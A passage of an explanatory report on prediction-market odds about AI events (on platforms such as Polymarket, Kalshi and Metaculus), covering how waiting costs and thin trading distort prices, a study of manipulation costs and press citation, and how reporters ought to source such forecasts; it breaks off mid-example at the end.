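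Gebele and Matthes looked for the same effect in Polymarket markets where one side had stayed at 90 cents or more for at least a week. They modelled the price of a near-certain share as its probability of paying out multiplied by a discount for waiting. These favourites won more often than their prices implied, and the gap grew by about 1.7 points for every 100 extra days until settlement. Adjusting for the discount removed between 48% and 88% of that growth, depending on how they estimated it. Traders seemed to demand an average return of between 3% and 7% a year, so the 4% in the example is realistic.

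A platform can reduce the problem by paying interest on the money in open positions. Kalshi pays US users with an average balance of at least $250 interest of 3.5% a year on both cash and positions, though it can change the rate at any time. A trader who could earn 4% elsewhere then gives up only about half a percentage point a year. The NO share in the example becomes worth about 95 cents, so traders have a reason to correct a YES price above 5%.

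The table shows the highest YES price that can stand uncorrected when every trader believes 3% and money earns 4% elsewhere.

| Time to settlement | Platform pays no interest | Platform pays 3.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 3.3% | 3.0% |
| 1 year | 6.7% | 3.5% |
| 2 years | 10.3% | 3.9% |
| 4 years | 17.1% | 4.9% |
| 10 years | 34.5% | 7.6% |

Interest helps less if traders compare a contract with shares rather than savings. *Long-Run Prediction Markets Just Got More Accurate*, an economist's post welcoming Kalshi's policy, puts the average return on a diversified portfolio of stocks at about 7% a year. For a trader who compares a contract with that return, the four-year ceiling is 26% without interest and 15% with it.

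Polymarket pays 4%, but only on selected markets. In March 2026 there were 13 of these, covering elections, national leaders and a ceasefire in Ukraine, and none was about AI. Other things being equal, a long-dated AI price near 0% or 100% is therefore easier to trust on Kalshi. Gebele and Matthes found that near-certain contracts traded closer to a dollar on Kalshi, though the two sites differ in many other ways that could explain this.

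Some of Polymarket's markets with several competing outcomes have another way to reduce the discount caused by waiting for a payout. A trader who holds NO shares in several outcomes can convert them and get part of the money back early. By Gebele and Matthes' formula, a four-cent discount on a near-certain share shrinks to about 0.6 cents in a market with eight outcomes. The wait should therefore distort prices less in a market of this type, such as one on which company will have the best AI model, than in a simple yes-or-no market with the same end date.

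Traders in many of the AI markets quoted in the news lose little interest by tying up their money until the contract resolves. The OpenAI contract had eight months to run when it stood at 16% in late April 2026. If traders could earn 4% a year elsewhere, they would have had no financial reason to correct that price if they all believed the probability was 14%, but they would have had good reason to bet against it if they believed 5%. Lost interest could therefore explain only a small error in the price, and a thin order book is a better reason to doubt it.

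Distant events are also harder to forecast. The Brier score, a common measure of error, is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. In Gebele and Matthes' sample, it was 0.032 for prices within 30 days of settlement and 0.107 for those more than 180 days away. Correcting for the cost of waiting improved these scores by less than 1%.

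### When a winner could never collect

Imagine a contract that pays a dollar if AI has killed everyone by 2030. A trader certain that this will happen has no financial reason to buy a YES share at any price, because nobody will be left to pay out the dollar or spend it. A NO share pays out in any scenario where its owner survives.

A pessimist has as much reason as an optimist to buy NO if the alternative is a savings account, because extinction would wipe out the savings too. Both should compare the two options only in the worlds with survivors, where NO always wins. With four years to wait and 4% interest elsewhere, NO is worth about 85 cents to such a trader whether they put the risk of extinction at 1% or 60%. (Someone who would otherwise spend the money straight away might want a lower price.) The price of YES can therefore sit anywhere from zero to about 15%, and where it sits in that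 range carries no information about the risk.

Such a price reflects the cost of waiting, plus whatever people will pay for reasons other than the payout. Some buyers may want to register alarm or make a joke, and others may hope to resell the share to someone more alarmed. Play money and the points on a forecasting leaderboard have the same flaw.

Manifold hosts several of these markets. In *AI Doom Markets*, Kendiukhov promoted a few that he had created. One was on how AI would kill everyone if it did, and its leading answer was a gradual takeover of resources. Another was on which organization would be responsible. He wrote that this market was still empty and its probabilities were therefore "meaningless". He is right, but traders would make the percentages look more credible without making them meaningful.

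People who want to bet on extinction get round this by paying the pessimist first, so that the pessimist can use the money before the world ends. The economist Bryan Caplan made such a bet in 2017 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expects AI to destroy humanity. Caplan's *Another End-of-the-World Bet* describes a later bet on the same terms with Greg Colbourn. Caplan paid Colbourn $250, and if biological humans are still around on 1 January 2030, Colbourn must repay $500, adjusted for inflation.

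The terms put a bound on each man's estimate of the chance of extinction. Ignoring interest, Colbourn expects to come out ahead if he puts that chance above 50%, or above about 42% if he could earn 4% a year above inflation elsewhere. The earlier bet is weaker evidence of belief because it ran for about 12 years. At the same 4% return, a pessimist would break even at about a 20% chance of extinction, so someone with a fairly modest fear of it could have accepted the bet as a cheap loan.

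Even these bets reflect more than beliefs about the question. Ted Sanders, a reader commenting on the original bet at Econlib (2017), described it as a bet on three things: that both sides would remember and bother to settle in 2030, that interest rates would stay low, and that the world wouldn't end. Sanders thought the first mattered most.

Colbourn's stated estimates are more informative than his bets. In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, which is about a separate bet that runs to the end of 2027, he puts the chance of doom at around 90% if AGI arrives, and he expects AGI within five years. A reporter who needs a number for extinction risk should quote a named person's estimate, like this one, rather than a market price.

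Contracts on AGI itself have a milder version of this problem. Someone who expects AGI in 2029 and extinction a few weeks later has little to gain from a contract that pays out between the two. If many of the people who expect AGI soonest think this way, the price will understate how likely they think early AGI is.

### Weak prices quoted as strong evidence

The OpenAI contract is a thin market with a confident description. When it stood at 14%, the accompanying text on a Struct page said its total volume of $68,600 "reflects strong engagement". That volume had built up since October 2025 and is about a fifth of the volume in the Anthropic valuation market. A single trader of moderate means could have supplied all of it.

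A contract about Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026, had more money behind it but a very unstable price. Traders bet on whether one of the site's agents would sue a human by 28 February. *Can An AI Agent Actually Sue You?* quoted the price at 45%, up from 19% earlier the same day. Wallstreetcn's *How far is it from AI agents suing humans?* (2026), published on 1 February, reported that the price had reached 100% at one point. Crypto Breaking News' *Polymarket Gives 70% Odds That an AI Agent Will Sue a Human* told companies to prepare for a legal test that the "smart money, quite literally" expected soon.

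The contract had drawn $663,000 in volume and 1,372 traders by the time it closed, according to Struct, so the totals were no higher when any of these articles appeared. The rules are a bigger reason to doubt the price than the volume. A court filing that named an AI agent as plaintiff was enough for the contract to resolve YES, even if no court recognized the agent as a person. Anyone who held enough YES shares would have profited from helping to arrange such a filing. The price was therefore partly a forecast of whether somebody would arrange a stunt, which is quite different from a forecast of AI agents asserting legal rights.

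On 10 October 2026, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) told investors that the figure was far too high to ignore because the participants had real money at risk. The same day, the same site's *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* (2026) argued that the 6% carried weight because of the "actual dollars at risk". Neither article stated how many dollars were at risk or gave the rules for deciding what counted as a pause or a burst bubble.

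Both prices might have been good evidence. The contracts had three and twelve weeks to run, so the wait for a payout would have distorted their prices by less than a percentage point, and winners could expect to be paid. But readers needed the trading volume, order book and contract rules to judge whether to trust the prices, and the articles included none of these. The second article also turned the 6% into a 94% chance that the "AI trade" would hold through December, which follows only if every serious fall in AI shares would have met the contract's definition of a bursting bubble.

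### When a thin market still beats a pundit

People usually defend market prices by pointing to markets much larger than these. *Mantic Monday*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, discusses a market that gave a 20% chance that Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, would be out of power before the end of the month. The post says this figure was a real help in judging how much the protests in Iran mattered, and argues that the several thousand people who had put $6 million into the question had probably found the best available probability. The OpenAI contract had about 1% as much money in it.

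A thin market can still be the best available source, because the alternative is often a commentator who gives no number and loses nothing by being wrong. Rasooly and Rozzi note that prediction markets are the only public source of probabilities for many questions. The markets in their main experiment had an average of 27 traders, yet the site that hosted them was well calibrated.

A thin market that somebody has nudged will usually remain more accurate than a badly informed guess. If someone pushes a well-calibrated price five points, its expected Brier score gets worse by 0.05², or 0.0025. A pundit whose estimate is 20 points off adds 0.04, which is 16 times as much.

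That argument is strongest when the contract settles within a few months, its rules match how readers will understand the question, and the price has been steady for several days. It is weaker for rare events. Pushing the price from 2% to 7% hardly affects the Brier score, but a reader deciding whether to worry about the event would see the risk more than triple.

It also assumes that the pundit knows no more than the traders. An engineer who works on Anthropic's training runs would be a better source than a market of outsiders on whether those runs are about to stop. Insiders can in principle trade on what they know, and *Mantic Monday* argues that this makes prices more accurate, but a thin market gives them little reason to do it. With $9,100 in open offers, someone who knew what OpenAI was going to announce could bet only a few thousand dollars near the displayed price, and might lose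 a well-paid job over it.

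## Which market odds the press quotes and what it costs to move them

A misleading market price does little harm until someone repeats it. Ibrahim and Zaki studied which Polymarket prices journalists repeat, whether a sudden price move makes a market more likely to appear in the news, and how much money it takes to move a price that journalists then quote. The study covers 2024 and 2025, so most data deals between newsrooms and prediction markets came too late to affect the results.

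### Linking trades to sentences

Ibrahim and Zaki collected 173.7 million Polymarket trades from the public blockchain where the site settles them, because earlier research had shown that the site's own feed often confuses purchases with sales. They also used the news database GDELT to collect 6,990 English-language articles that mention a prediction market.

They found 1,582 sentences in these articles that quote market odds, and they matched 918 of them to a specific market. A language model did the initial labelling, and two people checked it by independently coding a sample of 303 sentences without seeing the model's answers. The first person judged that 98.7% of the sentences did quote odds and that 97.6% of the matches were to the right market. The sample contained only sentences that the model had accepted, so the check doesn't measure how many quotations the model missed.

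Only 13 of the matched sentences were about Kalshi, too few to analyse, so the results cover only Polymarket. They also don't apply to forecasting platforms such as Metaculus.

### What happens after a price jumps

Ibrahim and Zaki found 44,976 price dislocations, which they defined as moves of at least five percentage points that come with heavy trading in one direction. Trading counted as heavy if net buying or selling was in the top tenth for that market over the previous 30 days. Some dislocations may have been manipulation, but a well-informed trader or news would leave the same pattern, and Ibrahim and Zaki did not try to infer intent.

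Ibrahim and Zaki took the articles that might concern a market's question and calculated what share of them quoted its odds. They used a share because a count of quotations would mostly measure how much news there was. For example, journalists quote election odds more in election week simply because they write more about the election. They then compared each market's share after a dislocation with its share in ordinary weeks, so a market that is always in the news can't create a difference.

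The share of relevant articles that quoted a market's odds was on average 33% higher in the three days after a dislocation than in an ordinary week. A rise of that size would take the share from 12% to about 16%. To see whether chance could explain the rise, Ibrahim and Zaki shuffled the labels "dislocation" and "ordinary" 1,000 times, swapping them only within the same topic and calendar week. The shuffled data almost never showed a rise that large (p = 0.001).

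The comparison uses only the 951 markets that both appeared in the articles and had weeks of each kind, far fewer than the number of dislocations suggests.

Ibrahim and Zaki's study also can't show that the price moves caused the coverage, because a debate or court ruling can move a price and make news on the same day. They compared markets that jumped with others on the same topic in the same week that didn't, and journalists still more often quoted the ones that jumped. But an event that mattered to only one market could also produce that result. The timing supports a causal link a little. Where they could date the first quotation, it came after the jump 74% of the time, and the rise was still 27% when they ignored quotations from the same day. Even so, traders and journalists may both have been reacting to something that neither dataset records.

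### The result for technology markets

Ibrahim and Zaki looked for patterns in the 2024 data and held back the 2025 data to test them. They decided in advance to count a topic's result as replicated if it had the same direction in both years and was statistically significant in 2025. The 2025 data were not fully held out, because they had looked at articles from both years while building the software that matches sentences to markets. The table gives their estimates converted to percentage changes in the citation rate after a dislocation.

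| Topic | 2024 | 2025 | Replicated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | +148% | +109% | Yes |
| Politics | +55% | +48% | Yes |
| Finance | +23% | +50% | Yes |
| Cryptocurrency | +32% | +2% | Yes |
| Culture | −59% | +7% | No |
| Weather | +102% | −63% | No |
| Technology | +27% | −9% | No |

The shuffling test gave cryptocurrency's 2% rise in 2025 the same p-value, 0.001, as technology's 9% fall, so statistical significance is a poor guide here to the size of an effect.

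In technology, there is no reliable sign that a jump in the odds leads reporters to quote them more often. Ibrahim and Zaki suggest that reporters already cover product announcements directly and have little need for the odds. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it.

The study also didn't analyse AI markets separately. Polymarket files its market on Anthropic's stock market valuation under "Tech", so contracts about AI companies probably fall in that category. A contract on an AI bill might well count as politics, where the link did replicate. The study therefore doesn't show that the press ignores jumps in AI odds.

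### Prominence counts for more than movement

Ibrahim and Zaki next asked which dislocations journalists quote. For 16,236 of them, they estimated how the chance of a quotation within three days varied with the size of the move, the cost of moving the market and the market's prior prominence. Size mattered least of the three, although they had expected it to matter more than cost. With each factor measured in standard deviations, the coefficients were 0.610 for prominence, 0.301 for cost and 0.159 for size. A market one standard deviation more prominent had 84% higher odds of a quotation, while a move one standard deviation larger raised the odds by 17%.

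Prominence here means how much money people had traded in the market before the price moved. The finding is therefore that journalists tend to quote heavily traded markets. This seems like good practice, and it makes the quoted prices harder to move.

Heavy trading may not make market odds better forecasts. *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) examined Polymarket prices before 208 unscheduled geopolitical events, such as military strikes and ceasefires. For each event, the study followed the most heavily traded contract that the event settled. Among events whose contract was trading one day before the first public report, only 56% had a price of 50% or more at that point. After adjusting for the type of event and the deadline, the study found no sign that heavier trading brought earlier warning. AI events could differ, but high volume alone is not a reason to expect a market to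 foresee them.

Press coverage also makes a market more prominent, since an article about it brings more visitors and probably more trade. Ibrahim and Zaki couldn't measure this effect.

A platform can also promote one of its own markets. When 24/7 Wall St. told investors about the 40% chance that Anthropic would pause training, its only listed source was a post from Polymarket's X account, which the page shows with no replies, reposts or likes. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Polymarket affiliates are spreading misinformation on X*, accounts that post news-style updates have paid partnerships with prediction markets. If more articles start from posts like these, prior trading volume may become a worse predictor of which markets the press quotes than it was in 2024 and 2025.

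### What a quoted price costs

Nobody has published full records of Polymarket's order books for those years, so Ibrahim and Zaki estimated the cost of moving a price from the trades themselves. For each type of share, they fitted a straight line relating changes in price to net dollars spent. For example, if $10,000 of net buying typically went with a rise of 2.5 points, they estimated that a five-point move would cost $20,000. The median estimate for a five-point move was $21,773 across all topics and $8,144 in technology.

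They then divided the cost by the chance of a quotation and called the result epistemic leverage:

epistemic leverage = median cost of a five-point move ÷ share of dislocations after which the press quoted the market within seven days

The name is slightly confusing because a higher figure means that a dollar buys less influence. In the least prominent fifth of markets, a five-point move cost $5,171 and the press quoted the market 0.55% of the time. Dividing the cost by the quotation rate gives about $940,000. In the most prominent fifth, the cost was $56,927 and the quotation rate was 6.93%, which gives about $821,000. Someone moving prices at random would need about 182 attempts per quotation in the least prominent markets and 14 in the most prominent.

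The table gives the study's own figures, which differ slightly because of rounding.

| Markets | Median cost of five points | Quoted within seven days | Epistemic leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least prominent fifth | $5,171 | 0.55% | $933,000 |
| Second fifth | $7,824 | 1.02% | $770,000 |
| Middle fifth | $16,573 | 1.66% | $997,000 |
| Fourth fifth | $25,947 | 3.88% | $669,000 |
| Most prominent fifth | $56,927 | 6.93% | $822,000 |
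| Culture | $7,020 | 2.39% | $293,000 |
| Politics | $15,766 | 3.47% | $455,000 |
| Technology | $8,228 | 0.68% | $1,200,000 |
| Sports | $41,014 | 0.74% | $5,580,000 |

More prominent markets cost more to move and are more likely to be quoted. Both the cost and the chance of being quoted rise at nearly the same rate, so obscure markets don't give manipulators better value for money. Ibrahim and Zaki conclude that the danger is in the few prominent markets that newsrooms already watch. They add that campaigns, industry groups and governments often spend more than a million dollars on less credible ways of influencing opinion.

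That conclusion seems too reassuring about the cost. As Ibrahim and Zaki acknowledge, a manipulator exchanges this money for shares, which can be sold again. Suppose someone in the most prominent group spends $56,927 to push a price from 50 to 55 cents, at an average of 52.5 cents a share. The price falls back to 50, and their sale then pushes it down to 45, so they receive an average of 47.5 cents a share and lose about $5,400. Fourteen such attempts would lose about $76,000, and the same $57,000 or so of capital could fund each in turn. On these assumptions, a quotation costs less than a tenth of the headline figure. It would cost even less if the price didn't fall all the way back, and in the deliberate price-pushing experiment on Manifold, much of the average push remained weeks later.

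If quotations rise by a third after a price dislocation, about three quarters of them would have appeared anyway, so counting only the extra ones would roughly quadruple the cost per quotation. A manipulator might not care whether an article would have quoted the market anyway, as long as it carries the price they produced. But the study records only that the press quoted the market within a week, and the price could have moved back by then.

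The figures also leave out the most famous markets, because Ibrahim and Zaki estimated costs only for shares with 1,000 to 50,000 trades. The main contracts on the 2024 presidential election must have had far more. Within that range, only 43% of the share types showed a clear relationship between spending and price. *Fill-Side Behavioral Concentration on Polymarket* (2026) warns that estimates of this kind of relationship can be unstable in thin markets.

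The study's citation rates are also inconsistent. It reports in its text that the press quoted the market within a week of about 1.4% of dislocations, but the rates it lists by topic average 2.7%. The dollar figures are best treated as order-of-magnitude estimates.

### Cheap to move, seldom quoted

The median for technology, $8,144, is the second lowest of any topic, above only culture. Among technology markets that had dislocations, the median was $8,228. Dividing that by the citation rate of 0.68% gives $1.2 million per cited dislocation, so by this measure headlines are expensive to buy through technology markets. But the rate reflects only about 25 cited dislocations out of 3,725, a small number on which to base a price.

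The rate of quotation is also the part of the calculation most likely to have changed. Press quotations of AI odds were easy to find in October 2026. *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場* (吳, 2026), an article on a Taiwanese news site, reported that Polymarket gave Google a 70% chance of having the best AI model that month and Anthropic 23%. It also reported that Meta had risen from about 1.5% to 3.5%, a move too small to count as a dislocation. If the press now quoted technology markets as often as it quoted political ones in 2024 and 2025, and the cost of moving them stayed the same, the $1.2 million would fall to about $237,000.

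The cost of moving the odds may have risen with trading volume, though. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) puts the combined monthly volume of Kalshi and Polymarket at under $5 billion in September 2025 and about $24 billion in April 2026. The fastest growth was in short-term bets on asset prices, so it may have done little to raise the cost for a contract on an AI company.

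Many AI contracts are still small. In early November 2026, the least traded range in Polymarket's market on Anthropic's valuation had a total volume of $12,323. Spending $8,144 there would equal about two thirds of that volume. Polymarket Explorer's *Best AI model on June 20* (2026) lists even less for a June 2026 contract on the best AI model, between $848 and $4,020 for each outcome. A five-point move in markets like these could cost far less than the median for technology.

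### Does quoting a price hide how it was made?

Rohanifar, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *Prediction Laundering*, argue that a market price reaches the public without the information about how it was formed. They draw on the philosopher John MacFarlane's description of how a listener can accept as settled a claim that the speaker made cautiously. On their account, Polymarket does this on a large scale. Its staff decide which questions people can bet on. The price then combines bets based on belief with bets made as insurance, and the main page doesn't show whether a few rich traders moved it. When the market settles, a plain "Yes" or "No" replaces any record of a dispute. News organisations that quote the percentage as an objective forecast complete the process.

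The study draws on four months of observing the platform and on sessions with 27 people. One participant said of a displayed 72% that "it feels like that is the truth", although she knew it came from guesses and incentives. This is good evidence that a percentage can seem more solid than its origins, even to someone who knows how it was produced. The evidence about hedging is thinner, because the participant quoted on it was describing what he would do if he bet on an election.

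Rohanifar and colleagues have no data on the press. They analysed no news articles and acknowledge that their sample doesn't represent people who see these prices only in the news.

Ibrahim and Zaki found that the press quoted the most prominent fifth of markets more than twelve times as often as the least prominent fifth. Journalists, or the search tools and partnerships that show them odds, are evidently selective. This counts against the strongest version of the argument, that journalists treat every percentage as equally authoritative. If they did, markets that are cheap to move should appear in the news about as often as others.

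Reporters can choose busier markets without telling readers where a price came from. Ibrahim and Zaki didn't count how many sentences gave the volume, the date or the contract's wording. Their closest measure is the 664 sentences (42% of the total) that quoted odds but that they couldn't match to a specific market. Some of these referred only to "betting markets" in general, so readers couldn't look up the price. Others may have gone unmatched for technical reasons, so 42% probably overestimates how often reporters leave the market unidentifiable.

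Odds quoted without a deadline can mislead readers. A week before the US struck Iran on 28 February 2026, Polymarket put the chance of a strike at 20% by the end of February, 63% by the end of March and 75% by the end of the year, according to Fan and colleagues. A reporter who left out the deadline could have written "20%" or "75%" and been accurate either way. Platforms can also disagree, which a phrase such as "the markets say" conceals. Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* describes research by Joshua Clinton and TzuFeng Huang, who found that four platforms gave different prices for the 2024 presidential contest.

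But it is hard to blame the platform when reporters omit its name or the market's deadline, since both are on the page and take only a few words to add. Ibrahim and Zaki recommend treating a price more like a source than a measurement, and attributing it accordingly. Rohanifar and colleagues are more persuasive about information that reporters can't easily see. They suggest that the page should flag it if three large accounts are behind a 70% price. Polymarket's trades are public, but few reporters on deadline will trace them through a blockchain.

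### Can a published price change the event?

In *Price as Focal Point*, Nechepurenko (2026) makes the more ambitious claim that a public price can affect the outcome it forecasts. The price shows everyone what others seem to expect, and people may act on that. Donors might abandon a candidate whose odds have collapsed, which would make the candidate more likely to lose. Bad odds could also have the opposite effect by alarming the candidate's supporters into working harder. The argument holds wherever a change in the price alone would change the outcome.

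The main example is Joe Biden's withdrawal from the 2024 presidential race. The odds on Polymarket that he would withdraw rose from about 19% before his June debate to about 50% the next day, and he withdrew in July. But donors and party leaders had also watched the debate and read the polls, and Nechepurenko accepts that the evidence can't show whether the odds hastened the decision.

To predict which price moves will influence people, Nechepurenko proposes a Signal Credibility Index:

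index = persistence × one-sidedness of trading × breadth of participation

The debate scores about 0.15 because the price of a Trump victory jumped 11 points and then lost most of that gain within four hours. The July attempt to assassinate Trump scores 0.68 because the price jumped by about the same amount and the increase lasted.

These scores have serious problems. Nechepurenko had no direct figures for how concentrated the trading was, assumed a moderate level throughout, and based the figures for one-sidedness on a qualitative reading of another paper. The debate's score comes from the contract on a Trump victory, but the story about donors concerns the contract on Biden's withdrawal, whose price was still far above its starting point a day later. One-sided trading also raises the score, although the paper notes that it can be a sign of manipulation. A campaign that used many accounts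 to push a price over several hours could therefore score as highly credible. The paper also does not test the scores against anything donors, journalists or voters did.

Nechepurenko also argues that a market can have the most influence when its price is least reliable. In the 2024 presidential market, the effect of a given trade on the price fell more than tenfold as the election approached, but public attention to the odds supposedly peaked in the summer. Nechepurenko could be right about this and Ibrahim and Zaki could also be right that the press prefers markets that are expensive to move, because a market can be the deepest on its subject and still be much thinner than it will be a few months later. The press might quote a new contract on a sudden event in AI, such as a pause in training, while trading in it is still thin.

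The paper's claim that the best-known platform is the least accurate needs more caution. It relies on Clinton and Huang's study of the 2024 election, which scored Polymarket at 67%, Kalshi at 78% and the much smaller PredictIt at 93%. A Kalshi spokesman told DL News that the study "completely misunderstands prediction markets". Scores like these depend on which questions a platform lists. Fan and colleagues point out that 74% of Polymarket's yes-or-no markets resolved "No", so a platform can look accurate by listing many unlikely events and pricing them low.

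There is much better evidence that bettors change events by acting on them directly. Dai and colleagues studied a Polymarket contract that paid out if Bitcoin's price was higher at the end of a five-minute window than at the start. After the contract launched in February 2026, net trading on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, rose by about half in the last ten seconds of each window, and the price then partly reversed. A side with at least a 90% chance just before the close normally lost 1% of the time, but it lost 34% of the time when unusually heavy last-second trading ran against it.

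In August 2026 Polymarket began settling the contract on an average price, which it soon calculated over a full minute, and the pattern largely disappeared. The accounts Dai and colleagues identified as likely manipulators made $7.4 million in the 79 days before the change and $8,000 in the 79 days after it. Their profits would probably have fallen somewhat anyway, because the researchers had selected the accounts based on past profits, but last-second trades also stopped deciding the outcome.

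Traders moved Bitcoin's price because they held a contract that paid them for doing so, and they could do it in seconds. The contract's public price played no part. Some AI contracts may have a similar weakness. The June contract on the best AI model settled by the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, which ranks models by users' votes. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found that an attacker could alter such a leaderboard if it lacked bot protection and other defences. This finding doesn't show that anyone has done so to win a bet, and the small sums in the June contract would hardly have justified the effort.

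A bettor has no comparable way to bring about AGI or get an AI bill through Congress. A market price could affect those outcomes only by influencing the people who read it. For example, a donor might stop funding a campaign for the bill after seeing its odds at 27%. Nobody has measured whether that happens, and the same number might persuade another donor to give more.

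## Writing a forecast into a news story

Six news passages from July 2023 to October 2026 show some of what reporters include when they quote a crowd forecast about AI. The sample is small and hand-picked, mostly from trade and investing sites, so it can show which details reporters leave out but not how often. The most thorough passage is from Miller (2026), *Understanding the Low Odds of a Federal AI Safety Bill by 2027*, which covers Polymarket's contract on such a bill.

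The entries cover only the headline and the sentences that carry the number.

| Passage | Platform | Event | Date of the number | Spread | Volume or forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Decoder, July 2023 | Metaculus | "Weak human-like AI"; the headline drops "weak" | "Currently" | No | No |
| The Information, late 2025 | Kalshi and Polymarket | OpenAI announces AGI in the following year | No | No | No |
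| Crypto Breaking News, early 2026 (headline only) | Polymarket | An AI agent sues a human; no deadline | No | No | No |
| Miller, 30 May 2026 | Polymarket | A federal AI safety bill becomes law, with a deadline | "Current" price | No | $99,000 |
| 24/7 Wall St., 10 October 2026 | Polymarket | Anthropic pauses AI training this month; no rules | Article's date | No | No |
| 24/7 Wall St., 10 October 2026 | Polymarket | The AI bubble bursts this year; no rules | Article's date | No | No |

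Every passage names the platform, but only Miller gives a volume and none gives a spread. The Information's "11% to 15%" reflects the difference between two markets, not a spread. When a market has several possible winners, a journalist can easily tell readers more by including a second price. An October 2026 article on a Taiwanese news site reported Google at 70% and Anthropic at 23% for the best AI model, so readers could see that the favourite had one serious rival.

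An article can give fuller sourcing for a poll than for a forecast. A 2024 Time piece urging Washington to prepare for AGI reports that most Americans expected AGI within five years, and it names the pollster, the AI Policy Institute, and the month of the survey. It also quotes Senator Richard Blumenthal as saying that "one to three years has been the latest prediction", but readers don't learn whose prediction that was.

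### Odds on an AI bill

The verb a reporter uses for a bill can change which event the odds describe. Polymarket had a contract on SB 1047, California's 2024 AI safety bill, and people traded $554,000 on it. The contract's title used the word "pass", but under the rules in Struct's *Will California pass SB 1047 AI safety bill*, the bill had to become law by 30 September 2024. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, as MultiState's *California’s Newsom Signs 18 AI Bills But Vetoes SB 1047* records. If the price was low, a reporter who copied the verb from the title would have given low odds for something that happened, and would have needlessly seemed wrong.

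The chance that a governor will sign a bill can be lower than the chance that it will become law. In September 2024, about 35 traders in *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047*, a play-money market on Manifold, gave a 17% chance that Newsom would sign the bill, 77% that he would veto it and 6% that he would do neither. In California, a bill that the governor neither signs nor vetoes by the deadline becomes law. The traders therefore gave SB 1047 a 23% chance of becoming law, and anyone who quoted the 17% as that chance would have understated it by about a quarter.

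The federal attempts to block state AI laws are even harder to describe in a phrase. In 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1, according to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025). Manifold's question *Federal AI preemption provision passes by July 14, 2025* covered only that provision. It had about 61 traders and resolved "No" in July.

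The idea came back within months. Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025) reports that in December 2025 lawmakers refused to put similar language in the annual defence bill, and the White House went back to considering an executive order. "The odds that Washington blocks state AI laws" could therefore refer to a budget provision, a clause in a defence bill or an order that Congress never votes on. One of these could be priced close to zero while another was quite likely.

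The date of a forecast matters as much as the wording. Metaculus' *Will the One Big Beautiful Bill Act contain a 5+ year AI* (2025) showed a 0.1% chance that the budget bill would become law with a moratorium of at least five years. The question opened on 30 June 2025, the day before the Senate vote, and was due to stay open for a year. The 0.1% probably dates from after the vote. If so, the 19 forecasters were mostly relying on news of the vote, and quoting the figure without a date would make it look like impressive foresight.

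Polymarket's contract on a federal AI safety bill shows how quickly a quoted price can go out of date. The price was 27% in late April 2026. In mid-May, Orrery's *The market moved*, a shareable card made from Polymarket data, gave it as 23%, down seven points in a day. By 30 May, when Miller wrote about the contract, the price was 13%.

The Orrery card suggests that traders may have been reacting to new information in mid-May. It also lists a volume of $151.51, but not the period it covers. If that was the day's trading, one small bet could have caused the whole fall.

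### What a poll story includes

Ibrahim and Zaki found that the press mostly quotes prominent markets. They propose that reporters who quote a price should at least give the venue, the contract's wording, the time, the recent volume, and whether the latest move came with unusually heavy buying or selling. They compare this to giving a poll's sample size and interview dates.

Newsrooms already have a routine for reporting how a poll was conducted. For example, Scripps News' *Most Americans doubt prediction markets can stop insider trading* ends with a short paragraph on the method. It gives the survey's sponsor (Scripps News), the pollster (Talker Research), the format (online), the sample (2,000 registered voters), the dates (14 to 22 April 2026) and the margin of error.

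The table lists the same details side by side. The entries for a market price follow Ibrahim and Zaki, except for the gap between bid and ask. The last column applies their idea to a platform without trading.

| What readers need | Poll | Market price | Metaculus forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who produced it | Pollster and sponsor | Platform | Platform |
| What it measures | Question wording | Contract wording, with the deadline | Question wording and main criteria |
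| When | Dates of interviews | Time of the price | Date of the forecast |
| How many | Sample size | Recent volume | Number of forecasters |
| How uncertain | Margin of error | Gap between bid and ask | Interquartile range, for a date |
| Anything unusual | – | Heavy one-sided trading | A large recent move |

Crowd forecasts don't come with a margin of error as polls do. The sample size alone implies a margin of about two points for a random poll of 2,000 people, but no formula calculates one from $99,000 of trading volume. The bid-ask spread and the interquartile range are no substitute, since the whole crowd could be wrong.

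A good poll tries to represent a population. Nathaniel Rakich, the managing editor of Votebeat, says in Columbia Journalism Review's *A Bet Is Not a Poll* (2026) that market odds are the conventional wisdom of "the type of people who put bets on elections". The article adds that there is no real way to audit why a market gives the price it does. This slightly overstates the difficulty for Polymarket, whose trades are public, but a reporter still has to guess why people made them.

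The last item on Ibrahim and Zaki's list is the hardest, because few reporters have the time or tools to compare a burst of trading with the market's usual level. They can instead check the price a week earlier and, if it was very different, print both figures.

Reporters should also attribute the number to traders, so "traders put the chance at 13%" is better than "the bill has a 13% chance". Santa Clara University's *The media needs to dig deeper into the value claims* raises the question of whether such a number is a chance or a "wealth-weighted belief", since some traders bet on a hunch and others only hope to resell at a higher price. Low prices may also overstate the chance. *The Economics of the Kalshi Prediction Market* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) examined more than 300,000 contracts and found that low-priced ones won far less often than buyers needed to break even after fees.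 The study covers Kalshi, so it doesn't show that a 13-cent contract on Polymarket is overpriced, but it is a reason not to report the price as the bill's actual chance.

If the outlet has a deal with the platform, the story should mention that too. In The New Republic's *The Media’s Embrace of Prediction Markets Could Be a Devil’s Bargain*, Dustin Gouker, who writes a newsletter on prediction markets, warns that odds may enter the news without a clear sign of sponsorship.

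### Two sentences rewritten

The Decoder's 2023 headline had Metaculus predicting human-like AI by 2026. With the figures from late July 2026, a headline of the same form would be:

> Metaculus predicts human-like AI by September 2027

A version that meets the standard might read:

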